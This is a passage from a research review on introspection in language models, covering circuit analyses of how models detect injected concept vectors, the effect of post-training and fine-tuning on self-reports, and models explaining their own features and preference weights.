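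This defence is right about the definition, but the meaning of "can" has to be specified. Ferrara trained adapters on 80 tasks to report which direction was active, and the adapted models then answered correctly on every held-out task they were tested on with the same wording. If "can use" includes whatever a model could do after such training, almost everything readable counts as accessible, and the distinction between the two disappears. "Can use" has to refer to what the model can do without further training, perhaps with a different prompt.

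A model can use a signal for one purpose but not for another. Qwen2.5-32B's choices depended on the pain direction, but its reports did not, and Kocielnik and colleagues' directions for behaviour and for self-description barely overlapped. Whether a model has access to a state may therefore depend on what the access is for.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* proposes that models keep a privileged set of representations available for report, deliberate control and flexible reasoning, on top of a much larger amount of automatic processing. If so, the question of whether a state is accessible would again have a single answer for some states. The pain direction could steer a choice as part of the automatic processing without belonging to the privileged set. The hypothesis predicts that a state a model can report should also be available for reasoning about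 unrelated problems, and that a state like Ferrara's should not be. A probe cannot test either prediction, because it would read both kinds of state equally well.

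## Why the signal does not reach the answer: circuit and training experiments

A probe can show how far a signal travels through a model, but not what stops it from reaching the answer. Researchers have investigated this by tracing the components that turn an injection into a report, and by changing models to see whether the reports improve.

### A default "no"

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced the path from injection to report in Gemma 3 27B. The team, which included Lindsey, asked the model Lindsey's question about injected thoughts. They tested 500 concepts, usually injected at layer 37 of 62. The model reported an injection in just under 40% of injection trials and gave no false alarms. It still detected injections when the prompt let it talk about any concept, and when the prompt penalized it for naming one, so it was not claiming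 to detect them just so it could mention the concept.

Besides attention, each layer of a transformer contains a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes the vector at each token separately. When the researchers replaced the output of the MLP at layer 45 with its average from uninjected runs, detection fell from 39.0% to 24.2%, the largest drop for any layer. Removing the attention part of a layer had little effect. The researchers then split the MLPs' work into features, much as the attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku did, and calculated how far each feature pushed the answer towards "yes":

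push = a · w·(u_yes − u_no).

Here a is the feature's activation, w is the direction it adds to the residual stream, and u_yes and u_no are the directions that raise the scores of the two answers. Macar and colleagues took the 200 features with the most negative push as candidate "gates". Many of them normally respond to text in or just before a negative answer to a question. The most important gate was most active without an injection, and an injection in either direction along a concept vector made it less active.

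A much larger set of features, which the researchers call evidence carriers, reduces the gates' activity. There are hundreds of thousands of them, mostly in the layers just after the injection. Each becomes more active as an injection in its preferred direction gets stronger. Some respond to a topic related to the concept, such as geology for "granite", and others to general properties of text, such as interjections. No small group of carriers had much effect on detection. But when the researchers reset all the carriers that feed the main gate to their values without the injection, the gate's activity roughly doubled.

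Resetting the gates cut detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying the gates' values from injected runs into uninjected ones made the model report an injection up to 25.1% of the time. The features that most favoured "yes" had no meaningful effect. In this model, an injection seems to produce a "yes" mainly by removing support for "no".

Naming the concept depends largely on components other than the gates. When the researchers supplied the claim of detection and the model had to name the thought, resetting the gates reduced its accuracy only from 57.7% to 46.2%. Detection worked best for injections in the middle layers, while naming kept improving as injections moved towards the last layers. Lederman and Mahowald had inferred a similar division between detection and naming from the models' wrong guesses and the timing of their answers.

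A circuit that works by weakening "no" resembles Sridharan's explanation, in which an injection merely disrupts the model's tendency to deny. In its simplest version, some concept vectors happen to point along a single direction that favours "yes". Macar and colleagues tested this by injecting the difference between two concepts, A − B, and then its opposite, B − A. If a single direction were responsible, at most one of the two injections could trigger a report. Both triggered one in 23.3% of cases for pairs of concepts that the model usually detected well, and in 3.2% for pairs that it detected poorly.

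This rules out a single direction, but a disturbance could still weaken "no" in many ways. Many gates respond to negative answers in general, so an injection might also reduce their activity when the model is answering something else. Recording the same gates during unrelated questions whose answer is "no" would show how specific the circuit is to questions about injection.

### How much the default hides

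Two changes to Gemma made it report injections much more often. Models learn in post-training to refuse some requests, and these refusals depend largely on particular directions in the activations. When Macar and colleagues removed the refusal direction, at a weaker injection strength than in the main experiments, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. The model both detected the injection and named the concept on 24.1% of trials, up from 4.6%.

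Most or all of the gain in detection could come from a lower threshold for saying yes. With 63.8% hits and 7.3% false alarms, d′ is about 1.8. The original model gave no false alarms, so its d′ is uncertain, but it would also be about 1.8 if the true false-alarm rate was 0.1%. In that case, the original model distinguished injected from sham trials just as well but reported far fewer of the injections.

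The result also bears on Shiller's concern that a trained denial can make weak evidence look strong. If "yes" answers appeared only because injections disrupted a learned habit of denial, removing the habit should have produced many "yes" answers on sham trials too, but it produced few. However, the gates remained after the refusal direction was removed, so the model still had a default "no" that an injection could disrupt.

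The second change was to add a bias vector, a fixed set of numbers, to the output of one MLP on every trial. The researchers trained it on 400 concepts to make the model report injections correctly, then tested it on 100 others. Detection rose by 74.7 points, and the rate of both detecting and naming the concept rose by 54.7 points, still with no false alarms. Lowering the threshold for reporting an injection would, alone, normally have increased false alarms too.

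The bias vector is the same on injected and sham trials, so it cannot carry information about which is which. That information must come from the rest of the model, whose weights the researchers did not change. This is the best evidence so far that Gemma under-reports injections that it could distinguish from sham trials. With the vector in place, the main gate contributed less and features in later layers contributed more, so the vector may have sent existing information to the answer by a different route rather than simply opening the gates.

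The size of these gains also makes an ordinary denial hard to interpret. At the weaker injection strength, the unmodified Gemma missed almost nine in ten injections, so an auditor who relied on its answers would have concluded that most injections left no usable trace.

### Separate parts for "whether" and "where"

Zou and colleagues found a similar division by studying attention heads in their task, which has ten marked tokens and a "none" option. They read the model's choice from its scores for the first word of the answer, so they didn't need another model to grade the answers.

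The heads that fetch the position are called router heads, and each model has one or two of them. These are the heads whose attention the researchers redirected in the experiment described earlier. Zou and colleagues also searched earlier layers for gate heads, which determine whether the model names any position at all. They selected 32 gate heads in each direction, 3–4% of all the heads in each model. In one test, they reset the gate heads' outputs on injected trials to their uninjected values. In the other, they copied the gate heads' outputs from injected trials into uninjected ones.

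| Model | "None" on injected trials | "None" after resetting gate heads | A position named on sham trials | A position named after copying in injected outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.7% | 81.5% | 10.6% | 41.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.3% | 60.7% | 37.2% | 69.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 23.8% | 80.7% | 12.2% | 62.6% |

On validation data, these heads had larger effects than random sets of 32 heads from the same layers. Some caution is warranted with Llama's figures, because the model named a position on more than a third of sham trials even before the researchers changed anything.

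The most informative test changed both groups of heads. When the researchers reset the gate heads but gave the router heads their outputs from an injected run, the models answered "none" on 54% to 76% of trials, even though the location was available in a late layer. When the researchers took the gate heads' outputs from an injection at one position and the router heads' outputs from an injection at another, the models named the router heads' position on about 38–40% of trials and the gate heads' position on 3–5%.

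#### Why some injections go unreported

Some concepts produced accurate reports and others almost none, even at the same layer and strength. An attention head decides how much to take from each earlier token by computing

score = k·q / √d,

where k is a "key" vector from the earlier token, q is a "query" vector from the current one, and d is their length in numbers. An injection changes the keys. For the well-reported concepts, the main change in the keys was only 1.08 to 1.22 times as large as for the others, but it lined up with the query 1.20 to 1.80 times as strongly. The affected token's score therefore changed up to five times as much. A state can be large and still go unreported if the heads are not set up to read it.

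Zou and colleagues also injected random directions of the same size, and the models named a position no more often than on sham trials. This result does not fully support their conclusion that the mechanism responds to what was injected and not merely to a disturbance. They had searched a large vocabulary for the 300 concepts that worked best, and had tuned the layer and strength for concept vectors. Many ordinary concepts also failed, so a random direction may fail because the heads do not respond to it, whether or not it has a meaning. Fornasiere and colleagues found that models could locate random noise, but they applied it in every layer and to a whole sentence.

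#### Where the two accounts agree

In both accounts, separate processes determine whether the model reports an injection and what it reports about it. Both studies also found that information about the injection's content or position can survive when the model answers "no". That fits the fading signal that Pearson-Vogel and colleagues saw in Qwen's last layers, although neither study traced the cause of the fading.

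The word "gate" has opposite senses in the two studies. Macar and colleagues' gates are active by default and suppress a report until an injection reduces their activity, whereas Zou and colleagues' gate heads promote a report when they carry the effects of an injection. Macar and colleagues also found that MLPs mattered and no single attention head was critical, while Zou and colleagues studied only attention heads.

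The difference in tasks probably explains some of this. In the ten-token task, the injection affects one earlier token, and only attention can carry its effects to where the model answers. Macar and colleagues followed Lindsey's procedure, in which the injection is also present where the answer begins, so the model needs less information from earlier tokens. The two circuit analyses also studied different models, overlapping only in the Gemma family, and there at different sizes. They could be describing two stages of one process, in which gate heads bring evidence to the last token and MLP gates there weigh it against a default "no". Nobody has tested whether the two sets of components are connected.

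### Why a base model can locate an injection it cannot detect

Macar and colleagues trace detection to post-training. The base version of Gemma claimed to detect an injection on 42.3% of sham trials and about 40% of injected ones, so its answers carried no information about whether an injection had occurred. In their summary, they describe the circuit as absent in base models, although they found that the main gate's response to injection was "substantially weaker" in the base model rather than missing.

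Olmo 3.1 32B began to distinguish the two kinds of trial only after direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The version saved after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates good answers, still gave many false alarms. Macar and colleagues reproduced the effect with 5,000 ordinary pairs of answers. After training on the pairs, the hit rate was 14.4 points above the false-alarm rate, compared with 13.5 points below it after training only on the better answers. Shuffling which answer counted as better removed almost all of the benefit. The subject of the pairs made little difference, and pairs from any one domain were enough to produce some ability.

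This seems to contradict Rubin and colleagues, who found that the base version of Olmo 3 could identify which of nine sentences had been altered with 89.6% accuracy. It is odd that a base model can locate a change when it cannot tell whether anything changed.

To name which of nine sentences was altered, the model only has to compare them, and the eight unaltered sentences in the same prompt provide examples of normal activations. The model doesn't need a threshold, because the prompt specifies that there was an alteration and the researchers accept whichever number scores highest. As Rubin and colleagues point out, this format avoids a bias towards "yes", though a preference for certain numbers can still affect the answers. In the yes/no task, the model has no unaltered passage for comparison and must judge whether the evidence is strong enough to override a default answer. A base model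 that answers "yes" about 40% of the time, whether or not there was an alteration, has no suitable default.

So post-training may teach the model when to say "yes" rather than give it the information behind that answer. Direct preference optimization could do this by making "no" a strong default that only some injections overcome. The model would then report injections less often, but its reports would be more informative. This explanation fits Fornasiere and colleagues' finding that the method made Olmo more likely to answer "no" to uncertain questions.

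This reconciliation is plausible but incomplete, because the studies also injected concepts differently. Rubin and colleagues chose an early layer and a strength at which localization worked best, while Macar and colleagues injected Olmo's concepts at layers 19 to 25. A direct test would be to give a base model and its post-trained versions the ten-token task, with and without the "none" option. If the explanation is right, the base model should do well without "none" and badly with it.

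### Training models to report injections

If a model contains information that it doesn't report, training may bring it out. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, tried this on seven open models. They added a concept vector at the last token of the prompt, about two-thirds of the way through the layers. They trained adapters on 500 concepts and tested them on 121 others left out of the training.

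Before training, Qwen2.5-7B detected 0.6% of the injections. Afterwards it detected 85.5% and named the right concept on 71.4% of trials, with no false alarms. DeepSeek 7B, a model of the same size, detected only 50.0% and named the right concept on 38.9% of trials. Qwen2.5-32B detected the most injections, at 95.5%. The vector was injected at only one token, so it was not active during most of the answer, which limits the direct leakage that Sridharan described.

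Training had taught Gemma 2 9B to detect one family of vectors well, but not altered activations in general. Fonseca Rivera and Africa used ten other methods to build new vectors for the same concepts, scaled them all to the same size, and tested the model on them. Detection was at least 64% for vectors whose cosine similarity to the original kind was about 0.7 or more, and at most 9% for those at about 0.3 or less. The training had rewarded this selectivity by including random noise as something to reject.

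The training also reduced Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems from 82.8% to 13.0%, though the Qwen models lost much less. Learning to detect injected vectors did not help the models resist them. When the researchers injected vectors that favoured a wrong answer to a factual question, the trained Gemma gave that answer 39.6% of the time, compared with 14.1% before training. All five models tested became easier to mislead, partly because untrained models often produced garbled text under strong injections, while the trained ones stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer. Ferrara's pain direction affected choices but not reports, whereas this training produced reports that did not correct the models' choices.

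Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, trained small Llama models on localization, which meant identifying which of ten sentences in a prompt had received an injection. Averaged over many layers and strengths, the accuracy of the 1-billion-parameter model rose from 9.6%, close to the 10% expected from guessing, to 60.6%. At its best setting, it rose from 15.4% to 100%. The averages for the 3- and 8-billion-parameter models rose less, from 14.4% to 34.7% and from 16.8% to 28.3% respectively. Both models already scored 100% at their best settings before training.

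The training method greatly affected the results. The smallest model averaged only 14.9% when trained with random noise in place of concept vectors, and 28.2% when trained with concept vectors at one fixed layer. Varying the layer during training forced it to learn something that worked across layers.

Hahami and colleagues also report that the ability carried over to a task they had not trained, choosing the more strongly injected of two sentences. The smallest model's average accuracy rose from 30.2% to 52.2% when the training also required it to name the concept. Guessing gives 50%, so the untrained model tended to pick the weaker injection, and the training mostly removed this systematic error. Accuracy at the best setting rose from 49.9% to 100%, which is better evidence of transfer, although picking the best of many settings inflates the result.

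### Training models to explain their own features

A model might also learn to describe internal states other than injected concepts. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) inserted individual features from Llama 3.1 8B into a model's input, as if each were the vector for a word, and trained the model to describe the kind of text that activates the feature. Existing interpretability methods supplied the correct descriptions. The researchers trained several models to explain the same Llama features and had another model score their descriptions of new features from 0 to 100.

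After training, Llama 3.1 8B scored 76.2 on explaining its own features. Without training, it scored 40.1 when the best of five attempts at each feature was counted. Qwen3-8B, trained in the same way, scored 70.3 on Llama's features, and the much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored 63.9. With 0.8% of the training features, Llama 3.1 8B reached 71% of its final score, compared with 35% for Qwen. Li and colleagues interpret this as privileged access, because a model explained itself better than other models could, including a more capable one.

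#### The shared-space objection

A less interesting explanation is that a model shares a format with its own features, which could let it describe them better than another model can without monitoring anything about itself. A feature is a direction in a particular model's activation space, so Llama 3.1 8B can use its own features directly, while another model has to learn to translate them.

Li and colleagues' own results support this objection. Llama 3 8B, an earlier relative with similar activations, scored 77.0 on the features of Llama 3.1 8B, as good as the target model. On ordinary activations, the target scored 49.7 and its relative 49.3, while Qwen scored 21.1. When the researchers fitted a linear map from the small model's activations to those of the 70B model before training the larger model to explain them, the 70B model's score rose from 63.9 to 74.1 on features and from 12.6 to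 33.8 on ordinary activations.

Song and colleagues' definition of introspection requires an advantage over any outsider with the same resources. The related model had the same advantage, so on this definition the feature results show that closely related models can read each other's activations, not that a model has special knowledge of itself. A shared format may still be part of access, since later layers can use earlier states only because they can read them.

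The objection applies less directly to another of Li and colleagues' experiments, in which the models saw only text. They added a hint, such as "Hint: A", to multiple-choice questions and trained models to predict how Qwen3-8B's answer would change without it. After training, Qwen predicted the result exactly 83.4% of the time, and Llama 3.1 8B 58.1% of the time. Before training, Qwen's accuracy was 8.9%, and it rarely predicted that the hint made any difference. A shared vector format can't explain the gap between the two models, since neither received activations as input. But the gap could arise because Llama, which is not closely related to Qwen, behaves differently from it. A model might also work out what it would answer with and without the hint and compare the two, as in Binder and colleagues' self-prediction tests.

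#### When the model changes after the labels

In explanation training, the labels describe the model as it was before training, but training then changes the model. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, used this mismatch to distinguish a model that imitates its labels from one whose explanations depend on its current behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B to predict the effect of removing a cue from a prompt, while discouraging other changes in its behaviour. Some of its answers changed anyway, so the fixed labels became wrong for those questions.

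On new questions where the old and current behaviour called for different explanations, the model's explanation fitted its current behaviour 79% of the time for hints in exam questions, 82% for moral judgements of a story told in the first or third person, and 63% for refusals that depended on the user's stated role. The model had no training on explanations of its current behaviour. If it had only learned to reproduce the labels, its explanations should have matched the old behaviour.

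Guo and colleagues then copied activations between pairs of prompts, one layer and token at a time, and measured the effects on the answer and on the explanation. The two sets of effects correlated at 0.89. In a model trained without the restraint on its behaviour, whose explanations fitted its old behaviour better, the correlation was 0.53. Some correlation is expected because both tasks begin with the same text, but the difference between the models suggests that better-matched explanations share more of the computation behind the answers. The model might still be predicting its answers by simulating them. Even so, this is stronger evidence than accuracy on fixed labels, because the explanation changes when the behaviour does.

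### Reporting decision weights

Features and hints concern single prompts. A preference is a more lasting state, and researchers can plant one by training. *Self-Interpretability* did this with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, each of which learned to choose between items such as apartments on behalf of 100 characters. Each character valued an item by a weighted sum:

value = Σ wᵢ · (xᵢ − minᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ),

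where xᵢ is the item's amount of attribute i, such as ceiling height, minᵢ and maxᵢ are the ends of its range, and wᵢ is a random weight from −100 to 100. Training included only the choices, never the weights. From later choices, the researchers estimated the weights that the models were really using, which correlated at 0.84 and 0.87 with the intended ones.

The researchers then trained the models to report the correct weights for 50 characters, tested them on the other 50, and repeated this with the halves swapped. The correlation between reported and actual weights rose from 0.54 to 0.74 for GPT-4o and from 0.50 to 0.75 for GPT-4o mini. Because the weights were random, the correct reports for one half gave the models no information about the weights of the other half. The models must already have stored information about those weights when they learned the choices, and the second round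 of training must have improved how they retrieved or expressed it.

The training also improved the models' reports about preferences they had before the experiment. This improvement matters more for practical use, since developers rarely want to know about preferences they have just planted. The result doesn't show that the same training would help a model describe a sequence of reasoning steps or a passing state such as an injected concept.

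#### The lag between choosing and reporting

Atkinson and colleagues repeated the choice task with open models and tracked their progress during training. Between 1,000 and 3,000 training steps, Qwen3-32B's choices improved only modestly, while the correlation between its reports and its choices rose from 0.25 to 0.83. For much of the training, the model could act on preferences that it could not describe.

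Removing the trained adapters from successive groups of layers showed that the information about preferences sat five or six layers earlier in the accurate reporter than in the inaccurate one. The adapters for single characters followed the same pattern. Reports depended most on layer 38 in both groups. Choices also depended most on layer 38 in accurate reporters, but on layer 49 in inaccurate ones.

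One natural interpretation is that the model puts preferences into words around layer 38. A preference stored at layer 49 could then affect a choice but would come too late for the report. The researchers offer a version of this as a hypothesis. The early failure would then be one of access, meaning that the state was unavailable to the parts of the model that produce reports.

Qwen3-14B normally learned the choices but never learned to report its weights accurately. Training only its first 10, 15 or 20 layers made its reports much more accurate. When only later layers were trained, the correlation between reports and choices was near zero or negative. This is good causal evidence that the choice of layers to train affects report accuracy, although it doesn't identify the mechanism that produces the reports.

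Among the Qwen models, only the largest showed the sudden improvement, and the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters ended with reports that were negatively related to their choices. Gemma 4 31B's reports could become accurate, but they improved either together with its choices or not at all. The lag also depended on how the researchers asked. In one run, Qwen3-32B could write out its reasoning before reporting, and its reports stayed fairly accurate throughout. It may have written out sample choices and inferred the weights behind them, which would be the external route that Lindsey's internality condition excludes.

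### Opening a path or teaching a skill

If training connects an existing signal to the answer, then the untrained model's denial hid information that the model could already use. But training might instead teach the model to compute something new, in which case the researchers created the ability they then measured.

We can't distinguish these cases by high accuracy after training. Like a probe, an adapter can learn to read any trace of an injection, including one the original model never used. Ferrara's fine-tuned Qwen reported every injection in its test, but this doesn't show that the original model was suppressing those reports.

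The experiments differ on whether training exposed an existing signal or taught a new skill. Gemma's bias vector and the decision weights favour an existing signal, because in both cases the training could not have supplied the information that the model reported. The 1-billion-weight Llama seems more like a case of a new skill, since before training it located injections at little better than chance even at its best setting. Fonseca Rivera and Africa's models fall somewhere between. In Gemma 2 9B, an injected vector rotated over successive layers towards a common direction that signalled detection. The untrained model transformed such vectors almost as regularly, but the result did not trigger a report when the researchers supplied it to the trained model. They infer that training redirected an existing process. Qwen3-32B's preferences fit neither description well, because continued training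 seems to have moved the information to where the model could report it.

A more decisive experiment would find the components that a trained model relies on for its reports and examine them in the original model. If training opened a path, those components should already respond to the state before training, and changing them should affect something the original model does. If they don't respond before training, or respond without affecting anything the original does, training taught the model to use them. Transfer would provide further evidence, because a model that learned to report one kind of state and could then report others without further training would be hard to explain as a narrow detector. Researchers would still have to check that the reports follow the state and not something correlated with it, as in Tang and colleagues' experiments.

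Researchers could make a particularly clean comparison by training the same kind of bias vector on Gemma's base model, whose answers do not distinguish injected from sham trials and whose gate barely responds to injection. If the vector worked only in the post-trained model, it would depend on a mechanism that post-training built. If it worked equally well in both, the information it brings out would not depend on that mechanism, and post-training would mainly have changed when the model answers no.
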